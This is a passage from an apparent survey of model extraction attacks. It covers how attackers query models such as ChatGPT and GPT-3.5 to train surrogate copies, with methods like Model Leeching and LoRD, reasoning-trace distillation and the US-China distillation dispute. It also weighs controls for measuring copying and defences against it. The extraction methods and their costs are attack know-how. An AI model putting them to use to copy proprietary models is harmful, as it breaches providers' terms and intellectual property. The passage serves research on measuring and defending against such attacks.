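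*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly separates targeted extraction, which aims at a particular behaviour or capability, from general extraction. Most experiments are targeted. A recent example is *JudgeStealer* (2026), which copies a model's ability to judge other models' outputs.

### Answering questions and writing code

In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's ability to answer questions about a paragraph. They sent the model about 100,000 questions from SQuAD, the dataset used in the BERT attacks, and asked for the exact answer from the text. After they discarded errors, 83,335 answers remained. Collecting them cost $50 and took 48 hours.

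They trained RoBERTa-large on most of these answers. The copy gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. It scored 87 F1 against the correct answers, the same as ChatGPT.

This success is limited because the victim, ChatGPT, wasn't especially good at the task. BERT-large reaches 90.6 F1 when trained on SQuAD's true answers, although on a different test split. Surrogates that Birch and colleagues trained on the true answers did about as well on SQuAD as those trained on ChatGPT's answers. Training on ChatGPT's answers mainly made the copies more like ChatGPT, raising their rate of exact matches with it by up to 10.5 points. The attack could still save money on a task without public labels. Birch and colleagues estimate that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600.

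*On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (2023) gives clearer evidence that a victim's answers can be valuable. The victim was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The better of the two surrogates was CodeT5, a 220-million-parameter model pretrained on code. The table compares training on the victim's answers with training on the answers that came with the public dataset used for the queries, and with training on examples from the same dataset as the test, which the attacker isn't supposed to have.

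| Task | Queries | CodeT5 before training | Public dataset's answers | Victim's answers | Test dataset's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code from a description | 2,000 | 1.40 | 11.53 | 24.84 | 24.21 |
| Translate Java to C# | 10,000 | 4.38 | 27.21 | 72.19 | 84.30 |
| Summarise code | 8,000 | 3.84 | 17.25 | 17.72 | 18.95 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the output resembles a reference answer, not whether the code works. Training on the victim's answers more than doubled the score on the first two tasks but added only half a point on summaries. The copy scored higher than the victim on translation and summaries.

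Part of the gain came from matching the expected format. CodeT5 scored 36.31 on translation when the victim's prompts contained no examples, and 72.19 when each prompt included a few worked examples of the desired output. Adding examples also raised the summary score from 10.95 to 17.72, because without them the victim's summaries were much wordier than the references.

With 5% of the query budget, CodeT5 reached about two-thirds of its full-budget score on writing code. It scored roughly 16.4 after about 100 queries, and the other 1,900 added about 8.5 points.

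A pretrained model can fail a test because it hasn't learned what output the task requires, so CodeT5's low scores before training don't justify the study's inference that the surrogate's ability comes mainly from something other than pretraining.

Both copies also helped find inputs that fool the victim. On code summaries, 9.5% of the altered programs found with the copy's help made text-davinci-003 fail on all three attempts, compared with at most 1.1% for three earlier methods. Birch and colleagues added misleading sentences to SQuAD paragraphs, and choosing the ones that worked best on their copy raised the success rate against ChatGPT by 11%. They don't report how well the attack works when they choose the sentences using a model trained on the true answers instead.

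### Learning from the surrogate's own attempts

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high score, often one based on human preferences. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, argue that plain imitation suits such victims badly, because the surrogate may memorise particular answers. Their method, LoRD, gets more out of each query by having the surrogate write answers too:

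1. The attacker sends a prompt to the victim once and keeps its answer, $y_{\text{vic}}$.
2. The surrogate writes two answers of its own to the same prompt.
3. After some training, the attacker checks how the surrogate's probability for each of its two answers has changed. The one that gained more becomes the preferred answer, $y^+$, and the other becomes $y^-$.
4. The next round of training makes $y^+$ and $y_{\text{vic}}$ more likely relative to $y^-$.

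Leaving out a final rescaling, the loss for one prompt is

$$L = -\log\frac{S(y^+\mid x)}{S(y^-\mid x)} - \text{clip}\left(\log\frac{S(y_{\text{vic}}\mid x)}{S(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where "clip" limits the size of the second term to keep training stable. Suppose that both of the surrogate's answers start with a probability of 0.010, and that training moves them to 0.012 and 0.009. The first has gained 0.18 in log-probability and the second has lost 0.11, so the first becomes $y^+$. The idea is that training towards the victim's answer should also make similar answers more likely. If neither attempt looks good enough, the victim's answer takes the place of $y^+$.

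The surrogate was Llama3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and the victim was GPT-3.5-turbo. BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. PIQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Task | Queries | Before training | Plain imitation | LoRD | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English, BLEU-4 | 16 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 31.3 |
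| German to English, BLEU-4 | 16 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 37.7 |
| Finnish to English, BLEU-4 | 16 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 25.2 |
| PIQA, accuracy | 64 | 62.2% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 82.8% |

Sixteen sentences are too few to learn Czech from, so Llama3-8B must have learned to translate during pretraining. The 16 answers from GPT-3.5 mostly taught it to translate when asked, in the expected form. Sixteen human translations might have worked equally well, but the paper doesn't test this. The results are therefore better evidence of how much a pretrained model can do with very few examples than of how much Llama3-8B learned from GPT-3.5.

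Plain imitation already closed 53% to 70% of the gap to the victim, and LoRD closed 66% to 79%. The paper's introduction gives the remaining gap as 0 to 3 points on translation and question answering, but in these results it is 4.3 points on PIQA and 5.6 to 6.9 on translation.

Liang and colleagues also report that LoRD reduces the number of queries by about 87% on PIQA. This figure compares how many queries each of the two methods used before it stopped improving, not how many each needed to reach the same accuracy. Both surrogates were pretrained, so this reduction is in addition to any from the pretrained start.

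They also tested soft labels, using the probabilities that GPT-3.5's interface returned for up to five candidate tokens at each position. Soft labels barely changed accuracy on PIQA (75.9%, against 76.0% for plain imitation). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they raised accuracy from 38.1% to 46.3%. But the victim scored only 41.4%, and the reported precision and recall imply that the correct option always had the same label, so a surrogate could have gained simply by favouring that label.

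### The choice of open-weight model

Liang and colleagues also tested seven sizes of OPT, an older open-weight model family, as surrogates. On German-to-English translation, the copies improved steadily with size, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Size made little difference on Russian, where the 30-billion-parameter copy did worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter copy did on German. Liang and colleagues suggest that a surrogate needs some knowledge of a language before it can learn to translate it from the victim's answers.

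The quality of the surrogate's pretraining can matter more than its size. Among five open-weight models that copied GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT did noticeably worse than the rest. Phi-3, with only 3.8 billion parameters, did about as well as Llama3-8B. (The paper calls its measure "fidelity", but it is the surrogate's task score divided by the victim's, which is closer to relative accuracy.)

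LoRD depends particularly on a good start because it learns from the surrogate's own answers. It sometimes did worse than plain imitation when the surrogate had fewer than a billion parameters.

### Imitating a whole chatbot

Gudibande and colleagues tried to copy ChatGPT's general abilities, not just its performance on one task. Their surrogates were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They didn't need to query ChatGPT, because people had already posted many ChatGPT conversations online. They collected roughly 87,000 conversations and answers, and trained the surrogates on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

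People who compared the outputs rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the copies did no better than the original LLaMA models on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes did worse. Adding more ChatGPT data didn't help, while switching to a larger base model did.

The copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. Gudibande and colleagues used a second, independent answer from ChatGPT as a rough upper limit on how similar two answers could be:

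| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The copy had fully picked up ChatGPT's tone by 20 million tokens. In one example, its explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but was completely wrong. The raters weren't experts and could easily miss errors like this.

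The copies also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and wrote fewer toxic replies. Liang and colleagues found a similar drop in toxicity when copying GPT-3.5. On one set of prompts, an automatic toxicity score fell from 7.9 to 4.9 with plain imitation and to 3.6 with LoRD, although LoRD didn't reduce profanity.

For comparison, Gudibande and colleagues trained other copies on just 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. These are the scores on that test:

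| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted pairs | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The targeted pairs closed 64% of the gap for the larger model and 36% for the smaller one, so the same answers helped the better base model more.

These scores depend on answer format as well as knowledge. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a correct fact inside a chatty paragraph can score zero. That could explain why training on conversations lowered the scores, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the conversational data and the tests. The 6,000 pairs can't contain the answers to most of the test questions, so much of the gain probably came from learning to give short answers from knowledge that LLaMA already had.

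Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a company with a much stronger base model is at little risk from imitation, but one that fine-tunes a public model on private data is more exposed. The providers in the BERT attacks are in this second position. Gudibande and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning or careful selection of queries, and their experiments leave open whether better methods could transfer more.

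### A newer test of both findings

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 or earlier. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six attacks with newer models and equal budgets. The victim was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the surrogate was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The attacker saw only text. Most of the queries were ordinary chatbot requests, and the rest came from public question sets. The table gives average accuracy on six public tests:

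| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% |
| LoRD | – | 57.41% | – |

SODA trains the surrogate to prefer the victim's answers to its own. QEDKS starts from a few questions and generates follow-up questions to the victim's answers.

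A hundredfold increase in queries made no difference to plain imitation. This fits the earlier finding that more ChatGPT data didn't improve general ability. Either the surrogate learned all it could from this source in the first hundred answers, or it learned little from any of them. Liu and colleagues don't report its accuracy before training, so their results don't show which.

With 10,000 queries, the plain copy also wrote less like the victim. A measure of similarity between their answers fell from 0.34 to 0.14, and the share of repeated four-token sequences in the copy's answers rose from 12% to 46%. The way the plain copy was trained may be the cause, because more data didn't create this problem for QEDKS.

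In the benchmark, LoRD was 3.7 points less accurate than plain imitation, the reverse of its original result. This is a weak test of LoRD, because Liu and colleagues trained for only one round, compared with 512 for Liang and colleagues. The benchmark's version of QEDKS was also incomplete. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes the original as choosing queries by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, but this part was switched off in the benchmark.

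The ranking also depends on the models. In another part of the benchmark, the victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the surrogate was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction training. QEDKS scored 5.7 points higher than plain imitation with 1,000 queries, whereas with the Llama models it scored 2 points lower. A surrogate that hasn't learned to follow instructions may gain more from a victim's answers, but the two comparisons also used models from different developers and scored accuracy differently.

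### Reasoning traces

Newer models often write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. An attacker who can see the trace gets much more training signal from each query. A two-token answer adds two terms to the loss, while a 500-token solution adds 500 and also trains the surrogate on the steps that lead to the answer.

The code study tried an early version of this in 2023 by asking text-davinci-003 to think step by step. This raised CodeT5's score for writing code from 23.39 to 24.84, but for translation it was slightly worse than a plain request. Two of the researchers read 150 responses for each task and found meaningful reasoning in only 13 of those for writing code and 7 of those for summaries.

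Liu and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough comparison with more capable models. Their plain imitation method trained the surrogate on the victim's whole responses, including any working, while their version of Model Leeching trained it only on the extracted answers. With 1,000 queries, the surrogate trained on whole responses scored 84.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 77.5% for the one trained on answers alone. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the surrogate trained on answers alone did better, scoring 63.4% compared with 58.6%.

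This is what we would expect if traces help with multi-step problems but not with recalling facts. However, the two surrogates also had different prompts, and the answers-only surrogate trained for twice as long at ten times the learning rate, so it may have lost mathematical ability that the other kept.

A better test would train three copies of one base model on the same questions. The first would learn from the victim's full traces, the second from the victim's final answers, and the third from correct solutions the base model wrote itself. If the third did as well as the first, the victim's traces would mostly be bringing out an ability the base model already had from pretraining.

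Chinese researchers began using the outputs of reasoning models early. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. This surrogate had more than five times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA that Gudibande and colleagues used. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

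### The dispute over American models

By 2026, the training of Chinese models on American models' answers, a form of distillation, had become a diplomatic issue. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some of this training could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

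On September 8, three US security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Anthropic and OpenAI had already complained about rivals copying their models.

Distillation isn't itself illegal, as AsiaOne notes, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Reuters described research by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Alibaba and the food-delivery company Meituan, none of which responded to requests for comment.

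Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official said that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and gave no measurements.

The papers Reuters describes show targeted extraction. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers at Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents on programming problems. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was reusing the result of one expensive query, since a team can save a good answer and train on it many times. These cases show that the practice is common,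 but they reveal little about how it affects the strongest Chinese models.

The imitation experiments support parts of both positions. A good copy needs a strong base model, which a few thousand answers don't provide. Companies such as Alibaba pretrain their own base models, so distillation can't account for everything their models do. But the imitation experiments were small. Anthropic's accusation involves more than 16 million exchanges, over 180 times as many examples as Gudibande and colleagues collected. They thought matching ChatGPT broadly from a weak base model would take an enormous and varied dataset, closer in scale to pretraining, and they didn't test one that large. Training a much better base model on 16 million exchanges aimed at particular skills could produce a far more capable copy than theirs.

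The most direct evidence would come from training the same base model with and without the American outputs and comparing the results on tests both sides accept. Only the Chinese developers could do this for their own models.

American developers also benefit from Chinese pretraining. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. They don't need to extract these models because the Chinese developers have published the weights.

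## Does the surrogate copy the victim, or only learn the same task?

A surrogate can score well because it has copied its particular victim's behaviour, or because it has learned the same task as any well-trained model would. Pretraining makes these two explanations harder to tell apart, since a pretrained surrogate already starts with so much ability. To separate them, we need to know what the same surrogate would have scored without the victim's answers.

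### The victim as a cheap labeller

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that attackers often take less from the victim than the literature assumes. Many attacks work only if the attacker can already get inputs like the victim's training data. The attacker then saves the cost of labelling the data, but not the cost of collecting it, which papers on extraction commonly count as a saving too.

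Their surrogates came close to the victim's accuracy when the attacker had enough in-distribution data:

| Task | Victim | Surrogate, 10% of the data | Surrogate, 50% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.54% | 79.21% (0.83×) | 92.09% (0.96×) |
| MNLI | 83.64% | 77.85% (0.93×) | 81.94% (0.98×) |

Shafran and colleagues found that surrogates trained on true labels, the victim's soft labels or its hard labels reached nearly the same accuracy, with some exceptions when the attacker had little in-distribution data. They also found that access to in-distribution data mattered more than how the attacker chose queries.

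The results of He and colleagues' BERT attacks fit this argument. When the queries were the victim's own training texts, the surrogates scored 86.5% on Trustpilot, 95.7% on Yelp, 94.5% on AG News and 96.8% on blog posts, all within half a point of the victim's score or above it. With the same number of queries from the better of the two outside sources, the surrogates scored 1 to 9 points lower.

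The argument is weaker for attacks with unrelated queries. In Knockoff Nets, a surrogate trained on the victim's outputs for random ImageNet photographs reached 0.89× the bird classifier's accuracy, though the photographs included almost none of the victim's species. A human annotator couldn't have replaced the victim, because a photograph of a truck has no true label among 200 bird species. Nor could an annotator have given true answers to the nonsense questions that Krishna and colleagues sent to BERT.

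### Replacing answers with unlabelled data

Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker with the right data may need only a few answers from the victim. They used MixMatch, a semi-supervised learning method that trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, partly by guessing the missing labels. The attacker had the victim's whole training set but none of its labels.

| Victim and its accuracy | Surrogate's training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
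|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 97.36% | Queried images only | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| | MixMatch | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 95.75% | Queried images only | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| | MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |

On both tasks, MixMatch did better with 250 queries than ordinary training did with 4,000. The victim's answers, an average of 25 per class, probably do little more than name groups of images that the surrogate can learn to tell apart using the unlabelled data.

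The paper doesn't report pretrained weights for these surrogates, so unlabelled images took the place of the public weights used in other attacks. The saving is at least as large as most of those measured for pretraining on CIFAR-10, but it depends on the generous assumption that the attacker has the victim's entire training set.

### When cheap labels are the prize

The strongest reply to Shafran and colleagues is that labels can be the most expensive part of building a model. If a human label costs $c_h$ and a query costs $c_q$, an attacker with $B$ unlabelled inputs saves

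$$B\,(c_h - c_q)$$

Querying the victim model for labels on 5,000 scans, instead of paying experts, would save almost $25,000 at invented prices of $5 per expert label and $0.001 per query. Shafran and colleagues concede this point for medical labels.

In the gallbladder attack by Raj and colleagues, the attacker needed only unlabelled ultrasound frames. Their best surrogate detected 90% of the malignant cases, compared with 93% for the victim and 71% and 73% for two radiologists. It also raised more false alarms than the radiologists, correctly clearing 76% of the non-malignant cases, compared with their 87% and 81%.

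Even here, it isn't clear how much the victim contributed. The frames came from public videos already labeled malignant or non-malignant, and Raj and colleagues deliberately ignored those labels. Comparing their surrogate with a second one trained on the video labels would have shown how much the victim's frame-by-frame diagnoses added.

A victim's answers can also be better training material than the true labels. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs by querying it with about 130,000 ImageNet images. Their best surrogate reached 64.5% accuracy, while the same method with ImageNet's own labels reached 62.5%. The victim's answers presumably worked better because it had learned from far more data.

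### How much agreement needs no copying?

Accuracy doesn't show whether a surrogate copied the victim or only learned the same task, because any model that learns the task will tend to give the same correct answers. Fidelity, which measures how often the surrogate agrees with the victim, should be a better test because it also includes agreement on the victim's mistakes.

But two models can have high fidelity without either having learned from the other. If the victim and surrogate have accuracies $a_V$ and $a_S$ and make their errors independently, their expected fidelity is

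$$F_0 = a_V a_S + (1-a_V)(1-a_S)\,q$$

where $q$ is the probability that two wrong answers match. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on between 81% and 82% of inputs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses the same 81% to argue that measures of similarity should adjust for accuracy.

Real networks agree more than this because they tend to get the same inputs wrong. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in random seed, or in both seed and training data. The share of test images on which a pair disagreed was close to each network's error rate. Two networks that are 90% accurate would therefore agree on about 90% of images, even though neither had learned from the other. Similarly, Krishna and colleagues found that separately trained BERT victims agreed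 with each other more than the surrogate agreed with its own victim.

In their attack on the Instagram-trained classifier, Jagielski and colleagues trained the same networks on the same images with either ImageNet's labels or the victim's answers, then measured each network's fidelity to the victim. Most extraction papers lack this comparison. The figures below use a lenient version of fidelity based on each model's top five classes. The last column is the share of the disagreement under ImageNet's labels that training on the victim's answers removed, $(F_{\text{victim}} - F_{\text{true}})/(1 - F_{\text{true}})$.

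| Surrogate | Images | Fidelity, true labels | Fidelity, victim's answers | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 130,000 | 82.95% | 84.18% | 7% |
| ResNet-200 | 130,000 | 84.96% | 86.36% | 9% |
| ResNet-200, semi-supervised | 130,000 | 86.29% | 88.16% | 14% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 93.93% | 94.64% | 12% |
| ResNet-200 | 1.3 million | 95.11% | 96.24% | 23% |

A fidelity of 96.24% does not by itself show that the surrogate copied the victim almost completely, because a network that had never received an answer from the victim already reached 95.11%. The victim's answers did make every surrogate more faithful, by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

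Shared mistakes aren't proof of copying either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many language models and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer, especially when both models were accurate overall. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly stated relationship.

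Starting from the same pretrained weights may add to this agreement. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights make similar mistakes, while models trained from random weights make different ones. The effect may not always be large. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of ResNet-50s from ImageNet weights, the two models in most pairs still disagreed about as often as each was wrong. A fair control for a pretrained surrogate should therefore start from the same weights.

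### How randomness limits a learned copy

Training depends on random starting weights and the random order of the examples. Even when both are fixed, small differences in a graphics processor's arithmetic can change the result. Jagielski and colleagues measured the combined effect on FashionMNIST, using networks with about 90% accuracy. Their attacker knew everything about how the victim was trained, including, in one version, its random seeds.

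| Inputs | Fidelity, same seeds as the victim | Fidelity, different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% |

The maximum fidelity a surrogate can reach evidently depends on the task and the training method. They conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set couldn't exceed about 93.4%, but this isn't a general limit. Elsewhere in the paper they mention a FashionMNIST surrogate with 95% fidelity, and their MixMatch copy of the SVHN classifier reached 97.6%. A bigger concern for an attacker doing reconnaissance is that fidelity falls sharply on unusual inputs, where the training data provide little guidance on what the model should do.

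An attacker who solves for the victim's weights instead of training a surrogate doesn't face this limit. On two-layer networks for handwritten digits, the direct method of Jagielski and colleagues reached 100% fidelity on test images for victims with up to 50,000 parameters, and 99.98% for one with 100,000. The method needs about 12 queries per parameter and raw logits at very high numerical precision. It doesn't work on deeper networks, so it can't replace a surrogate against most of the victims discussed here.

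### Equal fidelity, different answers

The attacker sees the victim's answers only for the inputs it sent, so many different surrogates can fit those answers about equally well. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* examines how much such surrogates might differ. Besides the BERT experiment described earlier, it uses Knockoff Nets and a second attack to copy three medical image classifiers and three models that make predictions about people from census data. The medical victims and surrogates were all ResNet-50s that started from ImageNet weights.

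As in the BERT experiment, the researchers made many versions $h$ of each surrogate $S$, with between 1% and 10% of it switched off. They then calculated two measures over $n$ test inputs:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq S(x_i)], \qquad \text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_h \mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq S(x_i)]$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single version disagrees with the original surrogate. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one version disagrees with it.

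Copies of a pneumonia classifier made with Knockoff Nets kept a fidelity of about 96% throughout. No single version differed from the original surrogate on more than 4.4% of the X-rays, but ambiguity, the share of X-rays on which at least one version differed from it, ranged from 30% to 72%. When the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the version that differed most from the original surrogate changed the prediction for 8% to 10% of people, even with no more than 3% of the surrogate switched off.

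The ambiguity figures are less alarming than they sound, because small differences add up across many versions. If each of 5,000 versions changed its answer on a different 0.02% of inputs, ambiguity would be 100%, even though any two versions would be almost identical. This seems to be roughly what happened with a model that predicts whether people have moved house, which had a discrepancy close to zero but an ambiguity between 40% and 100%. Discrepancy is more useful to an attacker, who will normally deploy only one copy.

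The versions of the census models also differed in how they treated white and Black people, for example in the gap between how often they predicted a high income for each group. A company using a stolen model could therefore get different results for particular groups than the original provider does, without the fidelity score showing it.

The study extracted only one surrogate per dataset, and all its versions are disturbed copies of that surrogate. Repeating the attack with new seeds would better test how much surrogates vary between extractions. The study also doesn't report the effect of disturbing the victim in the same way. If the victim's own answers were as unstable, the ambiguity would reflect the difficulty of the task more than a failure to copy.

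### Shared weaknesses

Adversarial examples test similarity at the points where a model is fragile. If an altered input that fools the surrogate also fools the victim, the two models share a weakness that an ordinary test set would probably miss.

He et al. made small spelling changes to texts to mislead their BERT surrogates, then counted how many of the altered texts the victim also misclassified. The query budgets are relative to the size of the victim's training set.

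| Victim | Soft labels, 1× | Soft labels, 5× | Hard labels, 1× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 48.6% | 47.3% | 40.2% |
| Yelp | 35.5% | 43.3% | 21.6% |
| AG News | 47.5% | 53.6% | 33.0% |
| Blog posts | 64.9% | 76.5% | 51.4% |

Switching to hard labels lowered these surrogates' accuracy by at most 2.6 points, but it lowered the transfer rate by 8 to 15 points. The surrogates trained on soft labels must have learned something about the victim that barely shows in their accuracy.

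Public weights matter here too. On AG News, a BERT-base surrogate's accuracy was nearly the same whichever of six pretrained models the victim was built on, but the transfer rate ranged from 27.7% for RoBERTa-large to 47.5% for BERT-base. He and colleagues also tried all four pairings of BERT-base and BERT-large, so the earlier formula for the gain from matching ancestry applies:

$$\frac{(59.3 + 47.5) - (37.2 + 42.7)}{2} \approx 13.5 \text{ points}$$

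The corresponding gain in accuracy is only about 0.5 points. Much of the transfer may therefore come from weaknesses in BERT itself. If so, an attacker could fine-tune BERT on true labels and find many texts that fool the victim without ever querying it. He et al. didn't train such a model. Their method did better than three older ways of altering texts, but they used the extracted surrogate to generate those texts too.

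In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) trained surrogate CIFAR-10 classifiers on a victim's labels and, as a control, "reference models" on the true labels. They then searched for altered images that would make the victim and its surrogates, but not the reference models, give the same wrong answer.

With the smallest alterations, new surrogates gave the victim's wrong answer 85% of the time and new reference models did so 42% of the time. With the largest alterations, the figures were 98% and 75%. Copying has a detectable effect, but models that had never learned from the victim still shared many of its weaknesses, even on images chosen to avoid this. Lukas and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some classes, such as cats and dogs, are naturally easy to confuse. Without a reference model for comparison, a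 transfer rate of around 50%, like several of those for BERT, is therefore weak evidence of copying.

Lukas and colleagues also tested a surrogate pretrained on a small-image version of ImageNet. After training on the victim's labels for CIFAR-10 images, it was as accurate as the victim (89.6% against 89.3%), but its answers to the altered images no longer identified it as a copy. It exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, and they suspect that it needed too little training to pick up the victim's peculiarities. When the queries came from a less similar collection of images, the test still identified the pretrained surrogate as a copy. Good starting weights and in-distribution data may therefore make a surrogate better at the task but less like the victim.

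### The controls a convincing study needs

To show that a surrogate has copied its victim, a study should train the same surrogate in several ways, keeping the starting weights, inputs and training settings the same:

- **On true labels.** The difference in accuracy shows whether the victim's answers are better than ordinary labels, and the difference in fidelity shows how much of the agreement depends on them. This control is impossible when the queries have no true labels, as with nonsense text.
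- **On another model's labels.** A second model of similar accuracy answers the same queries. This works even for nonsense or unrelated photographs, and it shows whether the surrogate resembles the model that taught it more than it resembles another model for the same task.
- **On no victim answers.** For a chatbot, this is the open-weight model's score before any training on the victim's outputs, with a prompt that explains the expected format. A new classification head can't do anything useful without labels, but a model such as CLIP can classify images from the names of the classes.

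Write $S_V$ and $S_W$ for surrogates trained on the answers of the victim $V$ and of another model $W$, and $F$ for the fidelity between two models. The part of the agreement that is specific to the victim is then

$$F(S_V, V) - F(S_W, V)$$

Suppose a surrogate has 92% fidelity to its victim, but would have 89% fidelity to that same victim if it were trained on another model's answers. Only 3 points then come from using the victim's answers rather than the other model's. If training on true labels gives 88%, another point comes from using a model's answers instead of them.

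Each version needs several runs, since differences of 1 or 2 points could easily come from the random seed. *CITED* (2026), a study of recognising stolen graph networks (models that work on networks of linked data), trained 15 surrogates and 15 independent models with the same five architectures. *SoK* also recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries, and does not rank attacks across papers because too many things change between them. With a pretrained surrogate, the curves for all the controls would show at which query budgets the victim's answers add anything to what the public weights and the attacker's own data already provide.

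## Which defences still work against a pretrained surrogate?

A provider can make copying harder by returning less information, refusing suspicious queries or altering its answers. It can also plant marks in its answers that help it recognise a copy later. Pretraining can weaken a defence indirectly, because a pretrained surrogate learns more from the useful answers that still get through.

Suppose that a filter refuses 80% of an attacker's 5,000 queries and answers a random 1,000. In Oliynyk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, going from 5,000 queries to 1,000 lowered the randomly initialised surrogate's accuracy from 72.3% to 50.4%, but the pretrained one's only from 89.1% to 82.3%. Someone who tested the filter on the first surrogate would find that it costs the attacker 22 points, when an attacker with public weights would lose 7. (The two surrogates also had different architectures.)

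A fair test would run the same defence on the same task against surrogates with and without pretraining. None of the studies below does this, although most used pretrained surrogates in at least some experiments.

### Returning less information

Atli and colleagues tested what happens when the victim returns only its top class. The surrogates' weights and the queries again came from ImageNet.

| Victim | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate, soft labels | Surrogate, hard labels |
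|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% (0.71×) | 18.0% (0.23×) |
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% (0.92×) | 41.9% (0.56×) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% (0.75×) | 53.6% (0.57×) |
| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% (0.83×) | 54.7% (0.77×) |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% (0.94×) | 91.6% (0.93×) |

They attribute the losses to the number of classes. This fits birds and Caltech-256 but not CIFAR-10, where the surrogate lost 17.5 points with only ten classes. (They describe the CIFAR-10 loss as low or zero, which doesn't match their own figures.)

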